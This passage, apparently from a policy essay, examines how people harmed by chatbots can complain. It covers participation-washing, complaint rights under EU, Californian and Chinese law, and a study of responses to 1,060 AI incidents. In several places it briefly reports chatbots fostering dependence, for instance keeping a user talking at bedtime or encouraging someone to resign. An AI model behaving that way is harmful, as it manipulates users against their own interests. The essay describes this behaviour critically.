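The complaint about labour predates chatbots. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three things called participation. In participation as work, people supply the data and labels a system needs, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views at some point in a project. In participation as justice, people have a lasting relationship with the designers and a real share of the power. They warn against "participation-washing", in which a company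 presents work or consultation as justice.

This criticism applies well to feedback buttons. Contractors on Project Lily earn more than $50 an hour for rating ChatGPT's replies, The Insider reports, while users who rate replies get nothing. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, allow the company to use feedback "however we choose without any obligation or other payment to you", even when a user presses thumbs down to protect other people.

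Supporters of participation mostly accept the criticism but draw a different conclusion from it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that participation can still benefit communities if they have real control over it. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. It asked Māori speakers to record themselves, and collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build language tools for them and kept control of the data, so the community could decide who else might use it.

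Te Hiku's approach suits a community with its own institution and a shared aim. ChatGPT's users are hundreds of millions of strangers who disagree about what they want from it, and no organisation represents them. The closest equivalent for people harmed by chatbots is probably a group like the Human Line. If it held its members' accounts and let companies use them only on certain conditions, such as reporting what changed as a result, its members would have some of the control that Te Hiku's speakers have. A company might well refuse those conditions because it already has plenty of conversations to train on.

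Paying users would address less of the problem. The man who can't stop talking to his chatbot doesn't want a fee for reporting it, and paying for every complaint would attract made-up ones. He wants the company to use his feedback to make the chatbot let people go to sleep, not to make it more engaging. Current terms don't assure him of that. If people like him stopped sending feedback in protest, companies would rely more on paid raters, who haven't experienced this harm themselves.

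### What the law gives people who complain

The laws that come closest to covering harm from chatbots mostly grant a right to complain, but not a right to an answer, a remedy or a changed model. Even the right to complain often covers only particular kinds of harm.

| Law | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act | The authority must take the complaint into account |
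| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation from the organisation that made the decision |
| California's SB 243 | People injured by a violation of its rules on companion chatbots | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and a court order against further violations |
| California's SB 53 | Any member of the public who knows of a "critical safety incident" | A way to report it to the state |

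Article 85 is the broadest of these, since anyone can use it and the complaint goes to a public authority. But the authority handles complaints under its own procedures, and the article doesn't guarantee the person a reply or a change. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act. Someone who has stopped ringing his friends because of a chatbot has suffered harm, but may not be able to point to a rule the company broke.

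Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an AI system is used to make a decision about them, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The organisation has to explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. A chatbot that encourages a woman to resign hasn't made a decision about her, so she couldn't use this right. European data protection law gives people a narrower right that does apply to chatbots. According to Google's notice, they may be able to have inaccurate personal data about them in Gemini's answers corrected.

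SB 243 lets people sue chatbot operators who break its rules. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An adult whose chatbot asks another question when he says goodnight can't sue under this law, because the operator hasn't broken any of these rules. He would have to rely on general product liability and negligence law, as Brooks has.

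SB 53 focuses on catastrophic "critical safety incidents", which include stolen model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A user's account of delusion or dependence will almost never qualify as one.

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services come closest to the man's case, at least in the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. The draft required companies offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to leave and not to obstruct users who wanted to. When a user asked to stop, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. Companies also had to provide a convenient channel for complaints, with published deadlines, and tell people the result. This gave users a right to an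 answer but not to a changed model, and a company could comply by replying on time that it had found nothing wrong.

A legal right to an answer is much easier to justify than a right to a changed model. The company would have to say whether someone read the user's account, how they understood it, what they decided and why. No law could sensibly give every complainant a right to a changed model, since users want opposite things and some complaints are mistaken.

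### What happened after 1,060 incidents

People harmed by AI are much more likely to get a statement than a remedy. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,060 incidents up to December 2024 from AIAAIC, a public database. It looks for four kinds of response: acknowledgment (public outcry and statements by those responsible), attribution (investigations and lawsuits), remedy (punishment and compensation), and reform (changes to products, policies and laws).

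| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgment of any kind | 54% |
| Attribution of any kind | 47% |
| Remedy of any kind | 15% |
| Reform of any kind | 28% |
| A statement from those responsible | 51% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| A change to the design of the AI system | 11% |

The study counts some denials as acknowledgment. After one crash, Tesla released a vehicle's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault, and the study groups this kind of response with apologies. The figure for reform is also higher than it should be. The study describes removing content and recalling products as remedies, but its percentages only add up if these count as reforms. Most people wouldn't call taking down one harmful image a reform, even though it is useful.

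Affected users brought lawsuits in 84 cases and joined public outcries in 28. The study lists 112 design changes, of which AI companies initiated 109 and affected users none. The companies were over four times as likely to make a statement as to change a design. Cases brought by regulators led to concrete consequences far more often than those brought by private individuals, which somewhat supports the idea that users need an investigator with legal powers.

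The incidents behind these figures come mainly from news reports, so they are probably more serious and more public than most, and companies may respond to them more than they would to a private complaint. On the other hand, the database misses changes that companies made without announcing them. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did most of the classification. Its classifications matched human judgements 87 per cent of the time on what had been done and 79 per cent on who had done it.

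Users may have prompted some design changes even though they were found to have initiated none. Only a company can redesign its own system, so a change that began with a user's complaint would normally appear in the data as the company's. TikTok, for example, added a Dutch version of its privacy policy after users complained, and we know about the complaints only because someone reported the connection. Users may have prompted many of the 109 design changes or hardly any, and they would be unlikely to know whether they had.

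SB 53 requires large AI developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and to send those who do a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. A company that can do this for an anonymous employee could do it for a user with a report number. Monthly updates on every thumbs down would be absurd, but far fewer people send a written account of serious harm. Even one update, sent after someone had read the account and made a decision, would be more than Brooks got from his first three messages.
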